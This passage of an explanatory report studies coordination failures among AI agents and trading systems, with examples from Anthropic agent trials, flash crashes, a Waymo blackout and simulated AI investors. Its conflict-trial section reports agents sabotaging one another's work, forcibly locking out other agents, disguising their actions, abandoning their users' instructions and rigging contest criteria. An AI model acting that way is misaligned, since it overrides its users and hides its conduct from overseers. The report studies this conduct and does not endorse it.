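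Telling the agents which teams to form, or naming one of them chief executive, made little difference. This seems to conflict with the success of leaders in the CooperBench rerun. The difference may be that those leaders combined and tested the code themselves, whereas the chief executive's role was to assign work.

A swarm did much better at finding security flaws. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects, share tips on a forum and review one another's findings. A separate agent judged whether each flaw was real and new. The Mythos Preview swarm found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Independent agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 flaws while processing 6.5 million tokens.

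The swarm found about ten flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about three. This comparison favours the swarm, because the independent agents had been told to search the core code and about half the swarm's discoveries were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. The swarm's advantage was that its agents could choose where to search, build their own tools and specialise. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, and the independent agents found nine that the much longer swarm search had missed.

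The search was also an easier kind of group work, because if one agent missed a flaw, the others' findings were still valid. In the game, one agent's change to a file could make another agent's work useless.

### Three agents with contradictory orders

In its conflict trial, Anthropic told three copies of a model to port the same software to different programming languages. The copies were at first unaware of one another. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched each for four hours.

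The copies mistook one another's changes for sabotage. Each then protected its own version in ways that undid the others' work, which looked to the others like more hostility. Their countermeasures became more aggressive, and some agents disguised what they were doing. All the models Anthropic tested began to escalate in this way, and they differed mainly in how the conflict ended.

An episode could end with one agent shutting the others out by force, all but one giving up, or all three accepting a truce. It could also never settle. Episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended by force or never settled, while most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

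Mythos 5's agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes, but in some of these, one agent had already locked out the others before it reversed course and negotiated. Stronger models can do more damage before they recognise the mistake. When an agent first found its work undone, it could have considered that the others might have different orders.

The users would not always have wanted a truce, either. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour it. The three orders were incompatible, so at least two users had to be disappointed, but people should have decided which ones. Agents that stopped and asked for a human decision handled the problem better.

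These trials used only Claude models, and each group consisted of copies of one model. They can show that a failure is possible and, because Anthropic kept the set-up the same, which Claude models are more prone to it. But they can't show how often it would happen in ordinary use, where instructions are less likely to contradict each other so directly, or how models from several developers would behave together. Copies might reach a truce more easily because they find the same proposals reasonable. The results also don't show whether the improvement came from greater general ability or from training on cooperation.

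The difficulty of combining work is not specific to Claude, since CooperBench found it in models from four developers. There is much less evidence that other models misread interference as hostility. Du and colleagues mention a case at the AI company Prime Intellect, where GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes to shared code and suspected its helper agents. It responded by giving its advisers read-only instructions, a much milder reaction than those in Anthropic's trial.

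### Robotaxis in a power cut

Detailed first-hand accounts of coordination failures in deployed systems are rare outside finance. One of the better documented cases involves Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco, which run on shared software but are not LLM agents. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of the city and knocked out many traffic lights.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. A car may also request confirmation that it is making the safest choice, according to a company statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2025). The company said its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco blackout. But eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes the company as saying the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests.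 The resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park.

A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can answer 40 requests a minute from its cars and normally receives 30. If a power cut raises the number to 50, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes, possibly in a traffic lane.

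The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted over 1,500 stalled Waymo robotaxis. Some cars may have been counted more than once, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put the fleet at about 1,000. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

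Each request was a reasonable precaution for the car that made it, but the power cut gave many cars the same reason to ask at once. Together, their requests exceeded a shared capacity that was adequate on ordinary days. Anthropic's agents overwhelmed their job queue in a similar way, although there is no sign that the cars were competing for answers. Waymo said the cars were not the main cause of the gridlock, and blamed the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights.

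Waymo announced a software update to help its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". Fewer requests for a second check should shorten queues, but the cars will then have to make more of these decisions without one.

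## What algorithmic trading crashes show

An exchange records the time, price and accounts involved in every trade, so investigators can reconstruct a market crash in much more detail than the stalling of San Francisco's robotaxis. They usually can't inspect the traders' software, though, so they often have to infer the rule behind each account's trades.

The best-studied case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. US share prices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5–6% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. According to UC Santa Cruz (2016), nearly $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint staff report on the crash, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints most of the report's summary.

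### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Worries about Greek debt had unsettled investors since the morning. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the value of orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion, so a large sale would move the price more than usual.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined human traders with several programs that also factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

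High-frequency traders, firms whose software trades within fractions of a second and rarely holds a position for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. The price fell by 3% in those four minutes.

There were too few long-term buyers, and the fast traders began passing contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-mini trading, but ended up holding only about 200 more. The value of waiting buy orders dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7%. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The price began to rise soon after trading resumed.

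### How rising volume led to faster selling

The fund's rule was sensible for a normal day, because a seller that accounts for only a small share of trading shouldn't move the price much. The fast traders were also sensible to hold few contracts, since that limits their losses when prices fall. But the fund's program used trading volume to measure how much the market could absorb, and the fast traders were creating volume while absorbing very little.

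Suppose, with invented numbers, that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute. Each contract the program sells changes hands five times, counting the first sale, before it reaches a long-term buyer. In the first minute, the program sells 900 contracts, or 9% of 10,000. These produce 4,500 trades and raise the total volume to 14,500, so the program sells 1,305 in the next minute. Its sales soon level off at about 1,640 a minute. If each contract changes hands 20 times instead, they don't level off:

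| Minute | Contracts sold if each changes hands 5 times | Contracts sold if each changes hands 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 2,520 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 5,436 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 10,685 |

The tipping point is reached when each contract changes hands about 11 times (1/0.09). Above that, each contract the program sells leads it to sell more than one in the next minute, and sales keep growing until the order runs out. The program follows the same rule in both columns, so a test in a calm market would not have revealed the danger.

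The real loop was weaker than the one in the right-hand column. According to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, the fund made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It would have made about 9% if its program had kept up with its target. The program probably fell behind because it based its sales on the previous minute's volume while volume was still climbing. The staff report says the program sped up as volume rose, but other sellers must have caused much of the final plunge.

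### From futures to shares

The fall spread to shares through arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price gaps between markets. When E-minis became cheaper than the shares they track, arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold either the shares or SPY, a fund that follows the same index. This trade normally keeps prices consistent, but on 6 May it also spread the selling pressure, and SPY fell by more than 6% in four and a half minutes.

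A separate crisis in individual shares began at about 2:45, just as the E-mini was about to recover. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far. When the systems stopped, staff had to decide whether to restart them. They asked whether the prices were real or the result of faulty data, and whether exchanges would later cancel some of the trades. Because so many prices were falling together, some feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms resumed with worse prices or smaller orders, others traded by hand in only a few shares, and a significant number withdrew completely.

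Market orders to sell, which accept whatever price is available, then met almost no buyers. For some shares, the only offers to buy were stub quotes, absurd prices that firms posted only to meet a formal duty to quote. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) cites the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their earlier value. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at prices at least 60% away from it, and the exchanges and the industry's own regulator later cancelled them.

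Each firm's automatic stop protected that firm. The staff report notes that one firm's withdrawal from the market may make little difference, but a crisis can develop if many withdraw at once. As with Waymo's cars in the power cut, people had added a precaution to each system without planning for every system using it at the same time.

### Pausing together and pausing alone

The exchange's five-second pause applied to everyone, whereas when a single firm stops, the others keep trading with one fewer potential buyer. As Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*, the exchange's software checked whether a chain of automatic orders was about to move the price by more than six index points, or a little over half a percent. If so, it stopped all trades but let traders enter, change or cancel orders. An auction then set a new starting price. This gave buyers time to arrive before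 anyone could sell at a worse price.

The staff report credits the pause with easing the selling and bringing back buyers. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. They found that the public feed of share trades started showing increasingly old prices for SPY at about the time the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began labeling these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards, close to the time of the pause. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the data and returned when the labels cleared up the confusion. But heavy trading may equally have caused the delays, and Aldrich and colleagues call their finding preliminary. The regulators didn't consider data delays the main cause of the crash.

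The pause also covered only futures, and some shares reached their lowest prices several minutes after the E-mini began to recover. The SEC soon approved circuit breakers for individual shares that would stop trading in a share on every US exchange for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee concluded that the futures pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short if important news broke.

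### Who caused the crash

CME Group objected to the focus on the fund's sale, which it called legitimate and normal. It said that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, that the fund sold more than half of them while the price was rising, and that no other trader knew the size of the order. CME had an interest in defending its market, but its figures are consistent with those in the staff report.

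The sale's share of total volume is a poor measure of its importance, however, because fast traders generated much of that volume by passing the same contracts back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts more than they bought, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. The fund accounted for about 35,000 of those sales, roughly the size of the whole imbalance. Without it, long-term sellers would have sold roughly 45,000 contracts, fewer than long-term buyers bought. This doesn't prove that there would have been no crash without the fund, because the falling price must have influenced some of the other buyers and sellers.

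The intermediaries couldn't fill a gap of that size. Kirilenko and colleagues analysed E-mini trading by more than 15,000 accounts over four days and classified 16 of them as high-frequency traders. Together, they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and a larger group of slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500. As the price fell on 6 May, the high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price changes in much the same way as on the previous three days, but the slower intermediaries' behaviour changed.

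An earlier version of the same study, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010), concluded that the fast traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse. The published paper is more cautious, but the two findings are compatible, because software whose usual rule is to sell quickly when its holdings grow can deepen a fall just by following that rule. A regulator looking for strange behaviour by the fast traders would have found little, although their rapid trading helped drive the fund's program.

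Aldrich and colleagues found the staff report's explanation consistent with complete records of orders, not just of completed trades. They also compared the crash with 9 August 2011, when investors were similarly anxious and the exchange handled more messages than on any other day. Prices followed a similar path that afternoon but didn't plunge. Anxious investors and heavy message traffic therefore weren't enough to cause a crash, which makes the large, fast sale a more plausible part of the explanation.

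The fund's program is harder to excuse than the other traders' software. It ignored prices that were easy to check, and the company had previously sold more carefully. Although this could be called a fault in a single agent, the same program would probably have done little harm on a calm day, and it could not have done so much harm on this one without the other traders' responses.

### A manipulator in the market

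In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes a program that placed four to six very large sell orders slightly above the current price. As the price moved, the program moved the orders too, so that other traders could see them but were unlikely to accept them. Sarao cancelled more than 99% of the orders. Many trading systems treat an excess of sell orders as a sign that the price is about to fall, so the fake orders could lead those systems to sell.

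According to CFTC (2015), Sarao ran this program continuously for over two hours immediately before the plunge, with close to $200 million of sell orders. The CFTC alleged only that he contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. In November 2016, he pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud and admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010 (CFTC, 2016).

Aldrich and colleagues, writing before the plea, considered it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. Using data from several days, they found that prices responded little or not at all to imbalances among orders at some distance from the current price, where Sarao placed most of his. His orders were also worth only about a twentieth of the fund's sale. Aldrich and colleagues can't rule out that some programs watched for distant imbalances and withdrew because of them, since nobody outside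 the trading firms knows the programs' rules. The guilty plea doesn't settle the question either, because Sarao could admit that he intended to move prices but had no special knowledge of what caused the crash.

Strictly speaking, the crash involved an adversary, because Sarao was cheating the other participants. It is still good evidence about harm without an adversary. The fund wanted protection against losses, the fast traders wanted small holdings, the arbitrageurs wanted to profit from price gaps, and the share-trading firms wanted to avoid trading on bad data. Sarao may have weakened the market beforehand, but none of them needed a manipulator to respond as they did. His presence matters more for estimating how often honest traders would cause such a crash by themselves.

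In August 2012, a faulty software installation at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent out millions of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. This was a malfunction rather than a coordination failure, because correcting that one firm's software would have prevented the loss.

### Treasuries, sterling and cryptocurrency

On 15 October 2014, the market for US government debt had a similar episode. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, which falls when their price rises, moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points during the day. Treasury & Risk's *Banks Called Out for Treasuries Volatility* (2015) notes that the yield had moved more in a single day only three times since 1998, each time after an important policy announcement. Much of the disruption took place in about 12 minutes starting at 9:33 a.m., when the yield plunged and then rose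 again.

The U.S. Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), written with the SEC, the CFTC and two parts of the Federal Reserve, did not find a single clear cause. It pointed to changes in investors' positions and their view of global risks, fewer waiting orders, and changes in who was trading and who was willing to take the other side. For six minutes, banks offered almost no trades. High-frequency firms kept trading, often on both sides of the same trade, so high volume was again a poor measure of how much new buying or selling the market could absorb. The yield returned to near its earlier level within minutes and ended the day only six basis points below its opening level, according to a summary by the law firm Proskauer.

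The pound fell by about 9% against the dollar shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. According to Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound*, one steep part of the fall lasted about eight seconds. BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), from a committee of central banks, treats the time of day as an important factor, because few of the main sterling dealers were at work. It also identifies two groups of traders who had to sell as the price fell.

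One group had placed stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level. The other had sold options, contracts that can oblige the seller to pay out more as the pound falls, and protected itself by selling pounds as the price dropped. These rules responded to price, rather than to volume as the fund's program did in 2010, so each sale could directly trigger the next.

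As in the other events, traders withdrew. Salmon (2017) said in *Market Functioning*, a Bank of England speech, that both people and automated systems had done so when prices moved unexpectedly. *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that investment banks and other dealers had made the fall worse by leaving. Replacing the software with people would therefore not have removed the problem, although people would have reacted more slowly.

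The sterling crash is a clearer case of harm without an adversary than the 2010 crash. Reporters had suggested that a trader might have deliberately driven the price down, but the central banks found little if any evidence of this, according to The Irish Times' *What caused October's sterling flash crash?*. BBC News' *No single factor behind sterling flash crash, BIS says* reports no significant losses among traders, so the harm was limited. The pound recovered without a market-wide pause, which would have been impossible because banks and other dealers trade currencies with one another in many places rather than on one central exchange. This is another reason not to attribute the 2010 recovery entirely to the pause in trading.

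Cryptocurrency exchanges had a longer cascade on 10 and 11 October 2025. Unlike the other crashes, it followed clear news, President Trump's threat of an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Many traders had borrowed heavily to buy. Suppose a trader buys $100 of bitcoin with $10 of their own money and $90 of borrowed money. A 10% fall would wipe out the $10, so the exchange's software automatically sells the bitcoin before the price gets that low. The sale pushes the price down further, closer to the level that triggers the next borrower's forced sale.

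The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of such forced closures within about a day. There was no common pause in trading across exchanges. When forced sales couldn't cover the losses, some exchanges also closed the positions of traders who had correctly bet on a fall, so that winners helped cover the losers' debts. This protected the exchanges from unpaid losses, but it created new risks for some traders who had relied on those positions to offset losses elsewhere.

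### What carries over to LLM agents

LLM agents could easily make the fund's mistake of relying on trading volume. An agent might take a long queue as proof that a service is popular, or many edits to a file as proof that work is going well, when other agents are producing the queue or the edits by reacting to each other. The fund's program would have been safer if it had also checked how many buy orders were waiting, since these nearly disappeared while volume soared. But spoofers can fake waiting orders, so a simple limit on price or speed might be more reliable.

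The crashes also suggest that a mix of different models may offer less protection than it seems to. The firms that stopped trading shares in 2010 had their own software and thresholds, but the price moved far enough within minutes to cross many of those thresholds. Ballestero and colleagues found that when models were trying to differ, different models agreed less often than copies of one model. That advantage could largely disappear if all the models receive the same alarm and have instructions to stop in response.

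Speed carries over less directly to LLM agents, because an LLM usually needs seconds to write an answer and so could not make thousands of separate trading decisions in 14 seconds. But LLM agents can write programs that act without waiting for the LLM's next answer, as Anthropic's agents did when they competed for job slots. Such a program could be as fast and rigid as the fund's, and the agent that wrote it might not check on it until the damage was done. Limiting how often the agent acts would not prevent this unless the limit also applied to the programs it writes.

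The most important difference from LLM agents is that trading programs of this kind followed fixed rules and didn't try to work out what the others believed or wanted. The fund's program could not consider why volume had risen. An LLM agent might look at the price, suspect that something was wrong and stop, or it might conclude that the others were about to sell and sell first. The crashes provide little evidence about which is more likely, or about the effects of wording and added reasoning.

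In the closest parallel, some of the people deciding whether to restart their firms' systems in 2010 saw prices falling everywhere and feared a disaster that nobody had announced. Their conclusion was reasonable given what others were doing, but the others were mostly reacting to falling prices too. Agents that can reason about one another could make the same mistake, even if none of them followed a rule as crude as selling 9% of the last minute's volume.

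## What simulated markets with AI investors show

The trading programs in past crashes couldn't consider what other traders were about to do. To study software that can, researchers put AI investors into simulated markets so that they can rerun the same bad day with one thing changed. In *Ex Machina*, Anand and colleagues simulated a mutual fund whose investors each decide whether to take their money out (redeem) or stay.

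### Why one investor's exit hurts the others

An investor who redeems gets a fixed payment of 1. To raise the money, the fund has to sell assets in a hurry at a discount, so each payment of 1 uses up assets worth 1 + λ. If W of the N investors redeem, each investor who stays receives the fund's later return multiplied by:

[N − W(1 + λ)] / (N − W)

Suppose there are ten investors and λ is 0.25. If nobody redeems, the fraction is 1. If four redeem, the fund uses 5 units of assets to pay them, and the other six share the remaining 5, or 0.83 each. If eight redeem, the fund has to sell everything and the other two get nothing.

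In the experiment, the fund had 50 investors, of whom 30 could redeem and 20 always stayed. Its later return was 2θ, where θ measures the strength of its investments. Redeeming is best when θ is below 0.5, even if everyone else stays, and staying is best when θ is above about 0.76, even if all the other investors who can redeem do so. Between those values, the game is a stag hunt, in which staying is best if enough others also stay but risky because they might not.

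At θ = 0.55, for example, everyone gets 1.10 if nobody redeems. If all 30 active investors redeem, they get 1 each, and the 20 who can't redeem get 0.69. The total payout falls from 55 to about 44, although the fund's investments were sound.

### Investors that learn by trial and error

Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. The program usually picks the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks one at random. Anand and colleagues trained these investors for 500,000 rounds.

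The learners coordinated almost perfectly. They all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. At that threshold, an investor would be indifferent between redeeming and staying if it expected each of the others to decide by tossing a coin. The learners therefore settled on the worse equilibrium in the narrow range between 0.50 and 0.56.

Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default. Investors who stayed shared a doubled return with probability θ and otherwise got nothing, which left the average return unchanged. The learners now kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.85, well into the range where staying earns more on average whatever the others do.

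Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, so staying earns 1.6 on average. Each default cuts a learner's estimate of the value of staying by 10%. Five defaults in a row would reduce an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, below the guaranteed payoff of 1 from redeeming. The chance of five in a row is about 1 in 3,000, but over such long training it will probably happen. The learner then redeems, and it sees the good returns that would correct its estimate only when it tries staying at random, which it does less and less often. Its exit also lowers the payoff for those who stay, which makes them more likely to leave too.

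Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burnt by a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. When θ is above 0.76, each learner is wrong about its own best choice, so this isn't strictly a coordination failure. But a fund is more likely to survive if one investor makes this mistake than if 30 do.

With smaller losses, the learners no longer redeemed in the range where staying is always best. In that version, a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, and the average return was unchanged. Slower learning mostly postponed the problem. At θ = 0.80, the learners at first settled on staying and later drifted back to redeeming. Faster learners drifted back sooner, and the slowest were still staying when the simulation ended.

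Learning algorithms don't always harm themselves. Anand and colleagues contrast their result with work by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, whose simulated trading algorithms learned to collude without communicating and earned more than they would have by competing. That collusion came at other traders' expense, but it wasn't a coordination failure.

### Investors that reason about one another

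Anand and colleagues also replaced the 30 active investors with copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. Each copy made one decision, and its prompt included the payoff formula and the exact value of θ. The copies all chose correctly when θ was very low or very high. In the middle range, some redeemed and others stayed.

The AI investors had identical prompts, and the researchers had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Tiny numerical differences between runs still made the investors' reasoning diverge.

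The copies usually calculated correctly that, at θ = 0.55, staying pays if no more than 13 of the other 29 active investors redeem, so poor arithmetic was not the cause. But an investor who thinks each of the others is equally likely to redeem or stay expects 14.5 redemptions and so redeems, while one who expects the others to choose the outcome best for everyone stays. Both lines of reasoning are sound, and the prompt gave no reason to prefer either. Some copies redeemed because they expected the others to redeem as a precaution, or because they wanted to avoid the worst case without estimating what the others would do.

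The split did less damage than a full run on the fund would have. If 15 investors redeem and 15 stay at θ = 0.55, the total payout is about 49, compared with 55 if all stay and 44 if all redeem. The 15 who stay get 0.98 each, slightly less than they would have got by redeeming. The disagreement also made the outcome harder to predict.

Adding default risk barely changed the copies' decisions, because they compared average returns and hadn't experienced a series of losses. When the prompt didn't mention funds or investors, more copies expected cooperation and fewer redeemed. Anand and colleagues suspect that mentioning money makes the model more cautious because of its training, but they didn't test this.

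### How noisy information produced agreement

In another version, the investors no longer knew θ. Each saw a private reading that could be up to 0.05 too high or too low, and the prompt explained how these errors arose. Although their readings differed, all 30 copies in the round the researchers analysed expected each of the others to redeem if its reading fell below some cutoff.

The theory of global games predicts this behaviour, with a cutoff of about 0.57 for this fund, and the copies' redemptions closely matched the prediction. This is surprising because the model made a single decision and had no chance to learn the cutoff from experience.

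The copies behaved similarly when the readings were accurate to within 0.01, so uncertainty about the fund probably didn't cause their agreement. The description of the readings may have led the model to recognise a textbook problem, and it sometimes identified the game as a global game in its reasoning. Anand and colleagues argue that the copies weren't just retrieving a known solution, because they disagreed in the earlier version. That argument doesn't cover the noisy version, where retrieving the known solution would produce the agreement the researchers found. Real investors read news reports that don't describe other investors' errors, and Anand and colleagues expect more disagreement if the prompt includes less detail about the readings.

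Copies that follow the same rule can still act differently. In the round analysed at θ = 0.55, 16 copies redeemed and 14 stayed, because their readings fell on different sides of the cutoff. The theory predicts that with very accurate readings, all of them would redeem at that value, although all would gain if they all stayed. Noise in the readings made the investors more predictable but didn't always make the fund safer.

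### How the researchers read beliefs from reasoning

To find out what each investor believed, Anand and colleagues had another language model read its written reasoning and identify the belief that settled the decision, the justification for it and the passage where the investor committed itself. A model then sorted the 30 results into a few categories, such as "expects the efficient outcome" and "assumes even odds".

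Using a model to extract investors' beliefs avoids asking them why they acted, which may prompt them to invent a reason afterwards. But the model was also given each investor's final decision, so it may have picked whichever belief best fitted that decision. The sorting instructions included a list of standard beliefs and allowed only three or four kinds of justification, which would make the results look tidier than the reasoning was. A stricter test would hide the decision from the model and check whether the extracted belief predicts it.

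### When shared models matter and when shared rules matter

The fund experiment had no market price that could fall as investors sold. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a market with such prices, where AI agents manage portfolios of shares in 20 large American companies for many clients. The agents follow programmed rules and are not language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real models.

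Each agent's opinion of the shares is partly shared by all AI models, partly specific to the model it runs on, and partly specific to the client. Half the agents have a volatility target, a rule that cuts a client's holdings when prices swing too much. If the target is 12% a year and volatility rises to 24%, the agent sells half the shares. Three in ten have a drawdown rule, which halves holdings once the client's portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak.

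Kohli first calculated how many independent investors the agents' opinions amount to. For a very large number of clients, the answer is:

1 / {(1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H]}

Here h is the share of the variation in opinions that is personal, and c is the share of the remainder that all models have in common. H measures how concentrated the market for AI models is, from near 0 for many small providers to 1 for a single one. If h = 0.4, c = 0.48 and H = 0.66 (a value based on current chatbot use), millions of clients have about as much diversity of opinion as two independent investors. With endless small providers, the equivalent number of investors would rise only to about 3.5, because the models would still have much in common.

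In the simulation, greater concentration among providers did not make market-wide losses worse, despite the investors' similarity. Agents usually prefer some shares to others, so they sell one to buy another. If they all do this, they crowd into the same few shares, but the market as a whole hardly moves. When Kohli made the agents act more strongly on their opinions, extreme price moves in single shares grew from 3.9% to 4.85%, while extreme falls in the whole index caused by the agents stayed at about 1.9%.

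Market-wide selling came mainly from the risk rules. When the whole market becomes volatile, every agent with a volatility target gets the same signal to sell, whatever it thinks of individual shares, and the sales add to the volatility. Speed made the selling worse. Agents that checked risk daily and traded at once caused extreme falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by automated advisers that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, with reviews spread over different days.

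Concentration did matter when a model made a mistake. Kohli made the agents using one provider's model too pessimistic for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% when it served 10%. When all providers' models made the same mistake, the market fell by about 1.2% however clients were divided among them. So the finding that shared opinions don't cause market-wide selling applies to ordinary disagreements about which shares to hold, not to a shared belief that all shares are about to fall.

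Kohli tested several remedies with agents managing 5% of the market. The table shows how each remedy changed the size of an extreme five-day fall caused by the agents.

| Remedy | Change in extreme fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No clear change |
| Much more personal opinions | +6% |
| Strong random noise in opinions | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' trading when it becomes very heavy | −35% |
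| Different risk settings for different agents | −52% |
| Slower trades, the cap and different settings together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients, and the cap took effect on only 0.7% of days, compared with about 15% when Kohli used it alone. It reduced extreme falls by 59–70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. The best remedy depended on the rule. Different settings worked well against selling caused by volatility targets, while slower trading worked better against drawdown rules.

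Kohli also replayed real share prices with agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 pandemic crash, the agents deepened the fall of nearly 40% by about 8.6 percentage points. In the slower fall of 2008, they raised the lowest point slightly, because they had sold earlier and were already buying again. The combined remedy cut the extra fall in 2020 to about 2.5 points, but that figure comes from three runs and its margin of error is just as large.

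These amounts depend heavily on assumptions, since nobody yet has data on large volumes of trading by such agents. Kohli's market has no bargain hunters to buy when others are forced to sell, which could soften a fall in prices. Its agents also can't reason about one another, as language models might.

### Warnings from central bankers

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, also warned at a European Central Bank conference in June that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same triggers (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She said the Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of agents lead them to herd. Seers (2026) of Reuters saw the speech as a possible change of course, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing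 rules were enough.

Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or "kill switches" for faulty AI models. Such a halt would limit a collapse but might do little about smaller falls. Kohli's simulated market stopped agents from pushing prices down further once the index fell 7% in a day, but the losses described above still occurred.

She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. In Anand and colleagues' fund, an agent with such a goal would not need to guess what others will do. At θ = 0.55, each redemption pays out 1 but uses up assets that would later have been worth 1.375, so an agent maximising the total payout would stay whatever it expected the others to do. But its own client would lose money if the others left, so clients would have a reason to choose a more selfish agent.

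Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). This warning doesn't contradict his earlier statement, which was about conditions at the time.

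The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two weeks later, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and the way groups of them interact. It also describes a danger that exists without AI, which is that many hedge funds borrow to follow similar strategies in government bonds. Their selling seems to have contributed to a recent rise in French borrowing costs. AI agents would join a market where correlated selling is already a problem.

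### How much trading AI does now

Few financial firms let AI agents trade by themselves. The best recent evidence for Britain is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, gives the main figures. Of the firms that responded, 80% used AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year. The percentages are uncertain because only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they reported on themselves.

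The same article says JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to make trading decisions. Breeden likewise said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she thought this could change quickly.

Despite these figures, software makes some trading decisions. Fixed trading programs have been common for years, and Anand and colleagues say that firms already make wide use of Q-learning in algorithmic trading. In their experiment, the Q-learners fled sound funds after a few losses, but the language models did not. Whether firms' own learning programs have the same weakness depends on how the firms train them, which outsiders usually can't see.

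Human approval may also do less to prevent correlated trading than it seems to. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions. If many of them ask similar models whether to sell when the market falls, they could get similar advice and follow it, even though each places the order personally.

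## Which failures could grow into systemic harm

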